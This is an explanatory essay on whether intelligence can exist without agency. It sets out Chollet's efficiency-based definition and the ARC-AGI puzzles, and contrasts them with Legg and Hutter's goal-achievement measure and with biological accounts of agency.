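# Can intelligence be separated from agency? Chollet's efficiency definition and the accounts that require goal-setting

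## What is being asked when we ask whether intelligence needs agency

Researchers in artificial intelligence, psychology, biology and philosophy disagree about whether intelligence requires agency, the capacity to act in pursuit of goals. People who learn and reason also want things and act to get them, but in machines intelligence and agency may not occur together. Engineers can build a system that does nothing but answer hard questions, and opinions differ on whether such a system is intelligent, or could become very intelligent while still only answering questions.

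Given a road map, the current traffic and a destination, a route planner can find a route across a country in moments, usually a better one than a driver would find with an atlas. But it has no desire to go anywhere, and it loses nothing if the driver ignores the directions and stays at home. The question is whether it lacks intelligence or only a purpose of its own.

Anyone who answers "only a purpose" leans towards the separation thesis, that a system can be highly intelligent with little or no agency. According to the rival entanglement thesis, intelligence requires agency. The planner example alone cannot settle which thesis is right, because there is a reason to call the planner unintelligent that has nothing to do with wanting. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns prior knowledge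 and experience into skill at new tasks, and a planner that runs a fixed search procedure gains no new skill. Chollet makes the same point about a chess program, which he treats as a product of its researchers' intelligence rather than as intelligent itself.

The harder case is a planner that quickly learns unfamiliar work, moving from roads to ferry timetables to hospital rosters after a handful of examples of each, but has no goals of its own. The two theses do conflict about this planner.

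### Four senses of having a goal

Much of the disagreement hides in the phrase "having goals", which covers four different things.

*Goal pursuit* is acting to bring about a target, whoever chose it. A taxi driver heading to the airport is pursuing a goal the passenger chose. *Goal inference* is working out from evidence a target that someone else has fixed. A visitor watching two people play an unfamiliar card game can work out what counts as winning without ever playing, so inferring a goal does not require pursuing it. *Subgoal choice* is choosing intermediate targets because they serve a target already given, as when the taxi driver heads for the ring road to avoid a jam. *Goal-setting* is choosing final targets that no one else has fixed, as when someone with a free Saturday decides, unprompted, to learn the accordion.

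Subgoal choice and goal-setting are easy to confuse from outside, since both produce a target that nobody mentioned. One way to tell them apart is to remove the original target and see whether the new one remains. If the passenger cancels, the driver no longer has a reason to take the ring road, but may still want to play the accordion.

*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) draws the same distinction using a driverless car. The passenger names the destination and the car works out how to get there, because no passenger could specify every manoeuvre in advance. On this account, most current AI agents have only this kind of freedom. People supply the end goal, and the system forms subgoals and carries out plans. Humans and other natural agents also form and revise their own end goals.

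Not everyone distinguishes goal-setting from goal inference. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduces a set of puzzle games for testing AI systems, lists goal-setting among the abilities the games test and describes it as identifying "interesting or desirable future states without explicit instructions". Yet every level ends at a win condition that the designers wrote and the player must discover, which is goal inference in the terms above.

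Psychologists often use a stricter definition of a goal. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) start from a psychological definition of a goal as a mental representation of some future object that an organism has committed itself to approaching or avoiding. They point out that only an animate organism could have such a goal, and they loosen the definition for machines. A machine's goal is a pair, *g* = (*z*, *R*), where *z* is a compact description of the target and *R* is a function that measures progress towards it. This gives goal-setting a concrete meaning in software. A system sets its own goals if it generates its own targets and scores its own progress, rather than using targets and scoring functions written by engineers.

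The word "agency" is used just as broadly. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) compares AI accounts that count thermostats as agents, biological accounts that equate agency with self-maintenance, and the more demanding account it defends, in which an agent deliberates using a model of the world. So a person who says that intelligence needs agency could be making a weak claim or a strong one, depending on which account they mean.

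### Seven test cases

Seven systems show how the four senses differ. The first is a thermostat that switches the heating on when a room gets too cold. The next two are an ordinary route planner and an ordinary chess engine, which follow procedures that programmers wrote. The fourth is a question-answering system that only returns text to whoever asks. The fifth is a bacterium that swims towards food, and the sixth is an infant about a year old. The seventh is a language model run as an agent inside a *harness*, which is software that passes the model observations, keeps its notes and carries out the actions it selects.

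| Case | Goal pursuit | Goal inference | Subgoal choice | Goal-setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Disputed | No | No | No |
| Route planner | Disputed | No | Disputed | No |
| Chess engine | Yes | No | Disputed | No |
| Question-answering system | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | No | No | Disputed |
| Human infant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Language model run as an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

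A "yes" under goal pursuit describes only how a system behaves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines an intentional agent as one whose goal-directed action rests on states such as beliefs and desires, and describes an ongoing debate over whether AI systems have any such states. We can answer "yes" for the chess engine without settling that debate.

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, the philosopher Leonard Dung sets a low bar for pursuing a goal. A system has a goal if it seeks some state across many kinds of situation and restores that state after a disturbance, and if crediting it with the goal helps predict what it will do. Bacteria meet this standard, and so do chess engines, because an opponent who thinks "it is after my queen" will predict the engine better. A pocket calculator doesn't, because it doesn't keep seeking or maintaining any state, and thinking "it is trying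 to get the sum right" doesn't help predict what it will do. The route planner is harder to classify because it searches among alternatives like a chess engine but stops once it has given an answer, like a calculator.

A thermostat restores a state after a disturbance, but only in one kind of situation. According to *Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on artificial superintelligence*, Jebari and Lundborg count it as a very specialised agent. Chai and Railton, however, think there is little agency in a comparable device, the motion-sensitive light switch, which responds to a stimulus.

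Dung offers some support to both sides on the question-answering system. Dung holds that the best way to predict a sufficiently complex language model is to attribute to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But Dung also holds that a model without added tools lacks autonomy, because it stays idle until someone prompts it, and efficacy, because it can only give text to a person who may or may not act on it. The system's "yes" for goal inference is less contentious, because a good system works out what the person asking a vague question meant.

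In one sense, the planner and the engine both choose subgoals, since the planner picks junctions that serve the destination and the engine picks captures that serve checkmate. But Dung counts sensitivity to means and ends as part of agency only if the system has learned it, and programmers built it into the ordinary planner and engine. An engine that taught itself through play would meet this condition. The question-answering system can write out sensible steps towards someone else's goal, but writing them down may not amount to choosing them.

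The bacterium shows that four senses may not be quite enough. *Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, to be an active source of what passes between the two, and to regulate that activity by its own norms. A bacterium steering towards nutrients meets all three conditions. A person with Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movements, but none of the person's own norms govern them, so the tremor is not an action. Nobody assigned the bacterium its target of staying alive, but it did not choose that target either and could not have chosen another. This counts as goal-setting if one stresses "no one else has fixed", but not if one stresses "choosing".

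The infant is the only case with a "yes" in every column. It chooses specific goals for itself, such as dropping a spoon from the high chair, even if evolution supplied the curiosity behind them.

The remaining case is a language model run as an agent. Russell and Norvig's textbook, as quoted in *Can AI systems have free will?*, describes AI systems that "create and pursue goals". *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues instead that these systems have no agency in any meaningful sense, because people set their purposes from outside. That is some reason to doubt that the model sets goals, but much less reason to doubt that it pursues them, since a taxi driver also takes the destination from someone else and is plainly doing something.

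### Three versions of the entanglement thesis

People who hold that intelligence requires agency may be making a claim about a concept, about what anyone can build, or about what anyone can measure. Evidence that would refute one of these claims may not refute the others.

The thesis can be a claim about definition, namely that the concept of intelligence includes agency, as the concept of theft includes an owner. No experiment can refute this version, because a defender can always refuse to call a system that lacks agency intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a similar point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Rival definitions of AGI assume different units of achievement and different values, so more evidence about what systems can do will not settle the argument.

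Usage does not settle the question either. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) collects well-known definitions from psychologists, and they disagree on this point. David Wechsler's includes the ability to "act purposefully", while W. F. Dearborn's, "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience", does not mention purpose. *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* suggests a better standard, which is to judge a definition by the explanatory power of the theory it belongs to. By that standard, the definitional version is weakened if a theory that leaves agency out can match one that includes it in predicting which systems will cope with new problems.

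Only a case of intelligence without agency would count against the entanglement thesis, which holds that intelligence requires agency. Dung observes that agency and intelligence do not always occur together, since every living thing is a minimal agent and a bacterium does not seem intelligent. The thesis allows this, because the bacterium is a case of agency without intelligence.

The practical version of the claim is that neither engineers nor evolution can produce much intelligence without agency. Chai and Railton come close to this view. They argue that for intelligence to have emerged in nature, the agency needed to sustain it had to evolve alongside it, because agents learn from feedback. An agent acts on an expectation and corrects its picture of the world when the outcome differs, so each action also tests that picture. They cite AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go to championship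 level by playing against itself and that, according to its developers, improved as they removed human input.

A single system with a great deal of intelligence and very little agency would refute the practical version. Chai and Railton themselves mention a candidate, AlphaFold, which people do not usually consider an agent because it only predicts protein structures. But AlphaFold is narrow, and the claim is about *much* intelligence. A convincing counterexample would have to learn unfamiliar tasks about as readily as the best agents of its day.

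The system's training would matter too. A question-answering system trained on human writing has learned from the records of countless experiments and mistakes, so a defender of the agency requirement can reply that agency was involved all along, on the part of the people who did the experiments and made the mistakes. But this reply weakens the claim from "an intelligent system must be an agent" to "somebody must have acted", which most supporters of the separation thesis could accept.

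The measurement version is a weaker claim. Legg and Hutter allow that something with no objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would then have no observable consequences. Refuting this would require a sound test that ranks systems by intelligence while they pursue no goal. Such a test might rank systems by their internal workings. Alternatively, the goal might belong only to the examiner, as when the question-answering system takes an exam and the examiner marks its answers against a key. Whether that exam refutes the claim depends on whether answering a question is already a form of goal pursuit, which the table marks as disputed.

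If the definitional version is true, the other two follow trivially, but neither of them implies it. One can consistently hold that intelligence shows only in the pursuit of goals while denying that pursuing goals is part of what intelligence is. Each version also changes with the sense of "goal" used, and the claim that intelligence requires goal pursuit is far weaker than the claim that it requires goal-setting.

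### The main positions

Chollet separates intelligence from agency. The summary accompanying MLST's podcast interview *Pattern Recognition vs True Intelligence* (2024) describes intelligence as a tool for turning information into useful models, distinct from what people do with that tool. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes goal pursuit part of the definition but lets the environment supply the goal through a reward signal. Biological and enactive theorists, who ground the mind in the way living things keep themselves going, require goals that belong to the system itself. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore exclude norms that an observer or designer applies from outside, and Barandiaran's *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025) traces agency from self-maintaining protocells to human autonomy. Researchers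 who study self-generated goals, in the developmental tradition that Colas and colleagues describe, make the practical claim that only a learner that invents and selects its own problems can build an open-ended repertoire of skills.

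## Chollet's definition: intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and abstractions

Chollet's separation of intelligence from agency builds on a distinction between intelligence and skill. In people the two usually go together. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can generally learn other things. But a program can play chess well without being able to learn anything else. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Chollet points out that neither the program nor what its makers learned by building it was much use outside similar board games.

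### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet describes two ways developers can "buy" skill for a machine without making it more intelligent. One is to build in the answers. An engineer can solve an IQ-test puzzle and write the solution as a program. The program will solve the puzzle, but neither it nor a chess program is more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof.

The other way is to supply more data. Given a large enough table of video-game situations with a good move for each, software could play almost any video game well by finding the closest match to each new situation and copying its move. It would hardly generalise at all. In 2019 Chollet thought deep learning systems worked in much the same way. OpenAI had trained a program called Five on 45,000 years' worth of Dota 2 games, and it beat top players. Within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not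 champions found reliable ways to win.

A high score is weak evidence of intelligence unless we know what knowledge the machine started with and how much practice it had. If two systems begin with similar knowledge and get similar practice at unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", allowing for its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* builds on this definition to define AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans".

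The *scope* is the set of tasks that the evaluator cares about. Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale for all intelligence and proposes human tasks as the scope. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but could not survive for long on the surface of Venus.

### Tasks, systems and skill programs

The formal version starts with a *task*, such as chess. A task has a state, which in chess is the current position, and three functions. The first generates situations for the player to respond to. The second, the *scoring function*, assigns a number to how appropriate each response is and gives feedback that may reveal the score fully, partly or not at all. The third updates the state after each response.

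In Chollet's scheme, an *intelligent system* produces a *skill program* that responds to situations in its place. The skill program is a frozen copy of everything the system can do at a given task at that moment. The system also has its own state and a function that updates that state with experience. For instance, a procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is a skill program. People who call an AI intelligent usually mean the finished network instead.

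In each training step, the task generates a situation, and the system writes a skill program without seeing the situation. The program responds, the scoring function returns a score and feedback, and the system updates its state. The sequence of situations, responses and feedback is called a *curriculum*. A teacher can arrange the curriculum, or the system can shape it through its own responses, as an active learner does.

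When training ends, the system's last skill program is run on new situations without the system's involvement. The program's *skill* is its average total score over all possible runs of this evaluation. Chollet warns against comparing the evaluation to a child taking a school test, because the child continues to think and learn during the test, whereas the evaluation only measures what the system had learned by a given moment.

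### Measuring difficulty, priors and experience

Chollet quantifies the other ingredients using algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in a string of symbols by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million alternating ones and zeros contain little information by this measure, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the full list. H(*s*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s*, and H(*s* | *t*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when given *t* as input.

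Programs are strings too, so the same measure applies to them. Let Sol be the shortest skill program that reaches the required skill at a task. Generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E) are all fractions of its length:

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol, IS₀) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | IS₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [H(Sol | ISₜ) − H(Sol | ISₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol)

Here IS₀ is the system before training, ISₜ is the system at step *t*, dataₜ is what it receives at that step, and Σ sums over all the steps. TrainSol is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations.

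Generalisation difficulty is the part of the solution that is still missing when one has both the untrained system and TrainSol. Chollet illustrates this with points on a line. In training, the point −0.75 has the label "false" and the point 0.15 has the label "true". A very short rule fits both by labelling a point "true" if it is greater than zero. If the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true", the short rule gets it wrong, but a longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. The simplest rule that fits the training data may leave out information that is needed later, and generalisation difficulty measures how much must be added back.

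Priors are the part of the solution that the system contains before training. Only relevant information counts, so adding an encyclopaedia of botany to a chess learner barely increases its priors for chess.

Experience is the information about the solution that a perfect learner could have extracted from the data at each step, beyond what the system already knew. A repeated lesson counts again only if the system has not yet absorbed it. In Chollet's example, a fast learner needs only the first ten steps of a curriculum and a slow learner needs all hundred, so the last ninety count as experience only for the slow learner.

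### The formula

Chollet combines these quantities as follows, with Pr standing for probability to keep it apart from P for priors:

I(IS, scope) = Avg over T of [ ω(T) × θ(T) × Σ over C of ( Pr(C) × GD / (P + E) ) ]

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I(IS, scope) | The intelligence of the system IS over the chosen scope |
| Avg over T | The average over every task T in the scope |
| ω(T) | The value the evaluator places on reaching sufficient skill at task T |
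| θ(T) | The skill threshold at which a program counts as solving T |
| Σ over C | The sum over every curriculum C that brings the system up to the threshold |
| Pr(C) | The probability that training follows curriculum C |
| GD | The generalisation difficulty of T for this system after curriculum C |
| P | The system's priors for T |
| E | The system's experience of T during C |

A second version replaces the threshold with the highest skill the system can reach on each task. Both versions center on the fraction GD / (P + E), which compares how far the system had to go beyond its training with how much relevant information it had. If programmers have built in the whole solution, GD is close to zero, and so is the system's score, however well it performs. An ordinary chess engine is therefore not intelligent by this formal definition.

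### A worked example

Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level of skill. Both start with 50 units of priors and face a generalisation difficulty of 100 units. The quick learner needs 150 units of experience and the slow learner needs 450.

Quick learner: 100 / (50 + 150) = 0.5

Slow learner: 100 / (50 + 450) = 0.2

By this measure the quick learner is two and a half times as intelligent, although a test of skill alone would put them level.

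The units can be bits of program length. In the paper, all three quantities are fractions of the solution's length, but that length cancels in the division. If the solution is 200 bits long, the quick learner's figures become 0.5 / (0.25 + 0.75), which is still 0.5. After priors, 150 of the 200 bits were left to learn. The slow learner's 450 units of experience are three times that amount, as though it had needed to see everything three times.

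The example covers only one task, so it leaves out the average over a scope and the weights for how much each task matters. It also assumes that both systems always reach the threshold. If the slow learner reached it in only half of its training runs, its score would fall to 0.1, because the probabilities in the sum would add up to a half.

The example also simplifies by holding the difficulty at 100 for both learners. Generalisation difficulty depends on the curriculum, and a longer curriculum may include situations closer to those in the evaluation. The difficulty would then be lower for the slow learner, and its score would be below 0.2.

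### Where the goals are

The scoring function belongs to the task, so the target comes from outside the system. The other two parts of the formula that reflect someone's preferences, the threshold θ and the value ω, also come from outside. Chollet calls both subjective, and the evaluator chooses them.

Chollet makes only one assumption about the goals of the intelligent system (IS), which is that its "goal" (the quotation marks are his) is to write programs that score well. He adds, "We do not attempt to model why the IS should pursue this goal." In terms of the four senses of having a goal, the definition assumes goal pursuit, at least in the thin sense in which a training procedure pursues a high score, but leaves out goal-setting. A route planner that quickly learned ferry timetables and hospital rosters could therefore be highly intelligent by this definition without having any purpose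 of its own.

Whether the planner would score higher with a module that generated goals depends on what the module does. Chollet does not discuss such a case, but the definitions are enough to work this out.

If the module is inactive during training, the score hardly changes. The formula has no term for goals, and the module adds almost nothing to the system's priors because it contains no information about the task. Chollet notes that irrelevant built-in knowledge adds only a small overhead, because the system has to navigate around it.

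If the module sets useful practice targets, the score can rise. The planner might try the most confusing ferry connections first, get more informative feedback, and reach the threshold more often or with fewer wasted lessons. But the improvement comes from the better curriculum, since a planner with the same abilities would get the same score if a teacher had chosen those exercises. The practice targets may not amount to goal-setting either, because they are subgoals if the planner would drop them once nobody wanted ferry routes.

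If the module gives the planner final goals that compete with the task, the score falls. For example, a planner that prefers scenic crossings will reach the threshold less often when the scoring function measures speed. So a system's own goals affect its score only by helping or hindering its learning of a task set by someone else.

In Chollet's basic formalism, a system's state resets at the start of each task, so a system that sets its own goals cannot carry over what it learned while pursuing them. Chollet says the definitions extend readily to lifelong learning. In that version, a system that had spent its spare time on its own projects might be better at learning when it began a new task. But any knowledge of the new task that it had gained from those projects would count as priors and lower its score for a given level of skill.

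### Abstractions and the kaleidoscope

Chollet returned to the definition in the third edition of *Deep Learning with Python* (2025), a programming textbook he wrote with Watson. In a chapter on the future of AI, they describe intelligence as a conversion ratio between the relevant information a system has about the world, whether from experience or built in, and its "future operating area", the set of new situations in which it can behave appropriately. A more intelligent system covers a larger area with less information.

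The 2019 paper also calls intelligence a conversion rate, so the ratio was not new. The main addition is an account of how a system could achieve a high conversion rate. If the future had nothing in common with the past, no amount of intelligence would help. *Deep Learning with Python* proposes that this never happens, because the world's apparent variety comes from a fairly small number of elements in endless combinations. Chollet calls this the "kaleidoscope hypothesis", after the toy in which mirrors turn a few glass beads into countless patterns. Someone from the seventeenth century who saw a jet plane might describe it as a large, loud metal bird that does not flap its wings, because they already know birds, metal and loudness.

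On this view, intelligence has two parts. *Abstraction acquisition* means extracting compact, reusable patterns from experience. *On-the-fly recombination* means selecting and combining some of these patterns into a model of a new situation. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, the more efficiently a system does both, the more intelligent it is. For example, engineers can land a rocket on the moon within a few attempts by combining general laws of physics, while a neural network that learned only from trial launches might need thousands or millions of them.

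The chapter also distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. One groups things by overall similarity, as when a person who has seen many beetles forms a rough idea of each type and matches a new beetle to the closest one. The other finds exactly the same structure in different things, as when a programmer notices that two pieces of code do the same job and replaces both with one general function. *Deep Learning with Python* associates similarity with perception and intuition, and shared structure with reasoning and planning. Neither kind requires the system to want anything, though planning requires a target, whether given to the system or set by it.

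The 2025 account in *Deep Learning with Python* is stricter about computation than the 2019 formula. It says that a player that needs to enumerate every possible chess move to find the best one is not very intelligent, and that brute-force search is a way of avoiding the need for intelligence. The 2019 formula has no term for computing effort, and the paper mentions efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk only as possible additions. A system that tried every possible program until it found one that fit three examples would use little prior knowledge and little experience, so it could score very well under the formula if that program also worked on new cases.

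Some of the chapter's wording seems to reintroduce agency. The chapter describes intelligence as the ability to use information efficiently to "produce successful behavior" in an uncertain future, and contrasts "automatons" with "intelligent agents". In the accompanying account of evolution, early brains stored fixed rules of the form "if this happens, do that", which worked as long as life was predictable. As animals and their surroundings became more complex, evolution could no longer supply the right rules in advance, and some brains began to work out new behaviour as they went along.

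But in this story, adaptability separates an intelligent agent from an automaton. *Deep Learning with Python* counts flies and ants as automatons, even though a fly looks for food and avoids the swatter. By this standard, pursuing goals isn't enough to make something an intelligent agent. "Behaviour" can be as simple as writing down the answer to a puzzle, since a response in the 2019 formalism is any string of symbols.

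The evolutionary story gives the entanglement thesis some support. "Successful" implies a standard of success, and for animals that standard was survival and reproduction, which no examiner set. The story explains why intelligence arose in creatures that had to act, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence could exist in something that never acts for itself. Chollet holds that it could when he calls intelligence a tool.

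### Puzzles with the target already fixed

Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, to put the 2019 definition into practice. ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. Each task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and an unstated rule turns each input grid into its output grid. The solver then gets a new input grid and has to construct the output, including its height and width. Grids have at most 30 rows and 30 columns, with up to ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

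ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* gives an example in which every grid is two cells by two, numbers stand for colours, and 0 is the background.

| Pair | Input, top row | Input, bottom row | Output, top row | Output, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1 0 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| Example 2 | 0 0 | 4 0 | 4 4 | 4 4 |
| Example 3 | 0 0 | 6 0 | 6 6 | 6 6 |
| Test | 0 0 | 0 8 | ? | ? |

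The answer is a grid full of 8s, because the single coloured cell spreads to fill the grid. The three example pairs contain no 8s, and none has a coloured cell in the bottom right corner, so a solver could get the answer by finding the rule but not by memorising the examples.

ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine more ideas. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes one in which coloured rectangles with different numbers of holes act as a key. The solver has to colour each of the other shapes to match the rectangle with the same number of holes. The symbols mean something only within that task, so nobody can learn them beforehand. The team tested candidate tasks on 407 people and kept only those that at least two people had solved. Successful attempts took a median of 2.2 minutes.

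The format roughly holds the formula's denominator constant. Every solver gets the same few examples, which controls for experience. The tasks control for priors by assuming only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have from birth or acquire very early: that objects persist, that some things act towards goals, how to count small numbers, and basic geometry. The test tasks are hidden so that developers can't build in the answers. If these controls work, the share of tasks solved indicates how efficient the solver is.

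It does not always work. Chollet and colleagues report that entrants in the 2020 competition together solved 49 per cent of ARC-AGI-1's hidden tasks, mostly by brute-force search through possible programs, so the team designed ARC-AGI-2 to be harder to solve this way. Large language models are a further difficulty because they start with far more than core knowledge, and Chollet had advised against using such a test on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. The 2025 textbook cites simple puzzles that no model of the time could solve as evidence that the models could not adapt to novelty, but such evidence quickly becomes outdated. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 that December.

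The solver does not choose a target in either version. The task's author fixes the rule and the correct output before anyone attempts it. A solver who turned the 2×2 grid into a chequerboard because it looked better would be wrong. The solver does have to choose the size of the output grid, but the rule determines the correct size. The solver's job is to infer the goal, and Chollet's captions describe several tasks in those terms, for example as having the "implicit goal" of completing a symmetrical pattern.

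Some of the puzzles do involve goals. In one, a line turns at obstacles on its way to a destination, and a person naturally sees it as trying to get there. Chollet includes goal-directedness among the priors for this reason, though he adds that solvers may not strictly need it. But a solver can recognise the line's apparent goal without wanting anything itself.

A question-answering system that never acted on the world could take either test in full. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the two versions as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", fluid intelligence being the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. The ARC Prize Foundation likewise describes them as tests of inferring rules from static pairs of inputs and outputs. In 2019, Chollet listed the static format among ARC's weaknesses. He proposed an alternative in which the solver could ask for new inputs and get feedback on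 each answer until it could reliably solve any new case, with a score that depended on how much feedback it needed. That would be closer to the formula because it would measure experience directly. The solver would decide when to ask for more inputs, but someone else would still choose the rule it had to learn.

### A working definition and its critics

Chollet offers his definition as a guide for research and for building better tests, not as the "one true" definition of intelligence. He accepts that other definitions may be valid in other contexts. So although his definition shows that a kind of intelligence can be defined precisely without mentioning goal-setting, it does not refute the definitional version of the entanglement thesis.

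The computer scientist Yuri Gurevich has doubts about both the mathematics and the concept. His mathematical objection, in *On a measure of intelligence* (Gurevich, 2024), is that the length of the shortest program that prints a string depends on the programming language. Theorists usually ignore this, because switching languages changes the lengths by at most a fixed amount. But that amount can be enormous, and generalisation difficulty is one length divided by another. Suppose the lengths are 1 and 100, giving a difficulty of 0.01. In a language that adds a million to every length, they become 1,000,001 and 1,000,100, and the difficulty is almost 1.

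Applying the same change to the worked example raises the quick learner's score from 0.5 to about 5,000 and the slow learner's from 0.2 to about 2,000. Priors and experience are differences between lengths, so the added million cancels out of them, but it does not cancel out of the generalisation difficulty. The quick learner is still two and a half times as intelligent, but the scores have lost their meaning. The weighting by difficulty has lost its meaning too, because every task now has a difficulty close to 1. A change of language that affected some programs more than others could also change the ranking.

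Fixing one language in advance would avoid this problem, but Gurevich adds that no program can compute these shortest lengths in general, or even approximate them to within a fixed error, so nobody can calculate a real system's score from the formula. Gurevich does not think this matters much to Chollet's approach, which can use the mathematics as inspiration without depending on it. ARC does not use the formula, and Chollet acknowledges that it does not measure the generalisation difficulty of its tasks.

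The conceptual objection to Chollet's definition is harder to dismiss. Gurevich accepts that efficiency in acquiring skills is one manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that "the sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to it. Gurevich reports that other critics ask whether the definition captures creativity or emotional intelligence. Gurevich put the definition to Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who has proposed a model of "educability" as an alternative to intelligence. Valiant agreed that Chollet had a model, but asked what real-world phenomenon it corresponded to.

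One way to answer Valiant would be to show that systems that acquire skills efficiently on a test also handle unfamiliar work well elsewhere. In 2019 Chollet had no such evidence for ARC, and he listed this as one of the test's weaknesses.

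## Intelligence as success at achieving goals

Chollet has to show that a high score on his test carries over to unfamiliar work elsewhere. A definition based on success everywhere avoids this problem. The AI researchers Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the best-known definition of this kind in *Universal Intelligence*. They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. In these definitions, an individual deals with something outside itself, succeeds at something, and learns or adapts, which would be pointless if it already knew everything about its surroundings. Legg and Hutter concluded that intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An environment can be anything from a game of noughts and crosses to a whole world.

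Robert Sternberg, one of the psychologists Legg and Hutter quote, describes intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". Their own definition is also about achieving goals, but it doesn't require the goals to be one's own.

### The argument from observable consequences

Legg and Hutter include a goal because they think intelligence would be invisible without one. Their argument runs as follows:

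1. If a system has no objective that it pursues by acting on its surroundings, nobody can observe its intelligence.
2. Intelligence that nobody can observe makes no practical difference.
3. A definition of machine intelligence should cover only the kind that makes a practical difference.
4. So the definition should require an objective.

Premise 3 is a choice about what to study, and Legg and Hutter present it that way when they limit their claim to "the concrete kind that interests us". An engineer could reasonably make the same choice, but someone who wants to know what intelligence is has no particular reason to make it.

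Without premise 3, the argument shows only that an observer needs a goal to see intelligence. A wine glass packed in foam is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, though dropping it would reveal the fragility. Intelligence, as an ability, could likewise exist without a goal to reveal it.

A defender could answer that anyone can unpack the glass and drop it, whereas a system with no objective cannot show what it can do. But an observer can supply the objective by offering a reward or setting an exam. If the system does well straight away, it presumably had the ability already. A system that needs retraining before it responds to any reward is a harder case, because the retraining might have produced the ability as well as the objective.

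Legg and Hutter's own view of definitions also weakens the argument. They compare intelligence with randomness. A sequence is random if it has no significant regularity, which no finite set of tests can confirm. They conclude that researchers should define a concept as cleanly as possible and accept that their tests will fall short of the definition. By the same reasoning, if intelligence is hard to observe without a goal, researchers should look for better tests rather than add a goal to the definition.

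They could reply that a property with no effects is different from one that is hard to test. When they discuss the philosopher John Searle's claim that a machine could appear intelligent without understanding anything, they doubt whether anyone could define "understanding" if it had no measurable effects. But the abilities of a system without goals would have measurable effects once someone gave it a task.

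Premise 1 is doubtful too. Legg and Hutter describe the C-Test, developed by José Hernández-Orallo, in which the test-taker continues letter sequences such as a, d, g, j (the next letter is m). They find it too limited, because success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator". Yet a spectator who keeps predicting correctly shows insight, and the only target involved is the examiner's. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, treats intelligence as a combination of predicting the future accurately and benefiting from the predictions. On that account, a pure spectator has only part of intelligence, but that part can still be observed.

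So the argument gives some support to the measurement version of the entanglement thesis, and very little to the definitional version.

### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter formalize their definition by having an agent and an environment take turns. On each turn, the environment sends an observation and a *reward*, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going, and the agent responds with an action. Legg and Hutter chose a reward, much as animal trainers use treats, because building in a goal would limit each agent to that goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude anything that lacks language.

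The measure is the sum

Υ(π) = Σ over μ of [ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ) ]

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The sum covers every environment that a program could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

There are infinitely many of these environments, so they can't all count equally. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. A complicated formula, 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48, also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 as the fifth. Because simple environments carry more weight, an agent that bets on simple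 explanations will do better on average.

An extremely complex environment can still be easy. If it gave the full reward whatever the agent did, an agent that did nothing would get the maximum score. The weighting can also be separated from the rest of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to performance in a wide range of environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

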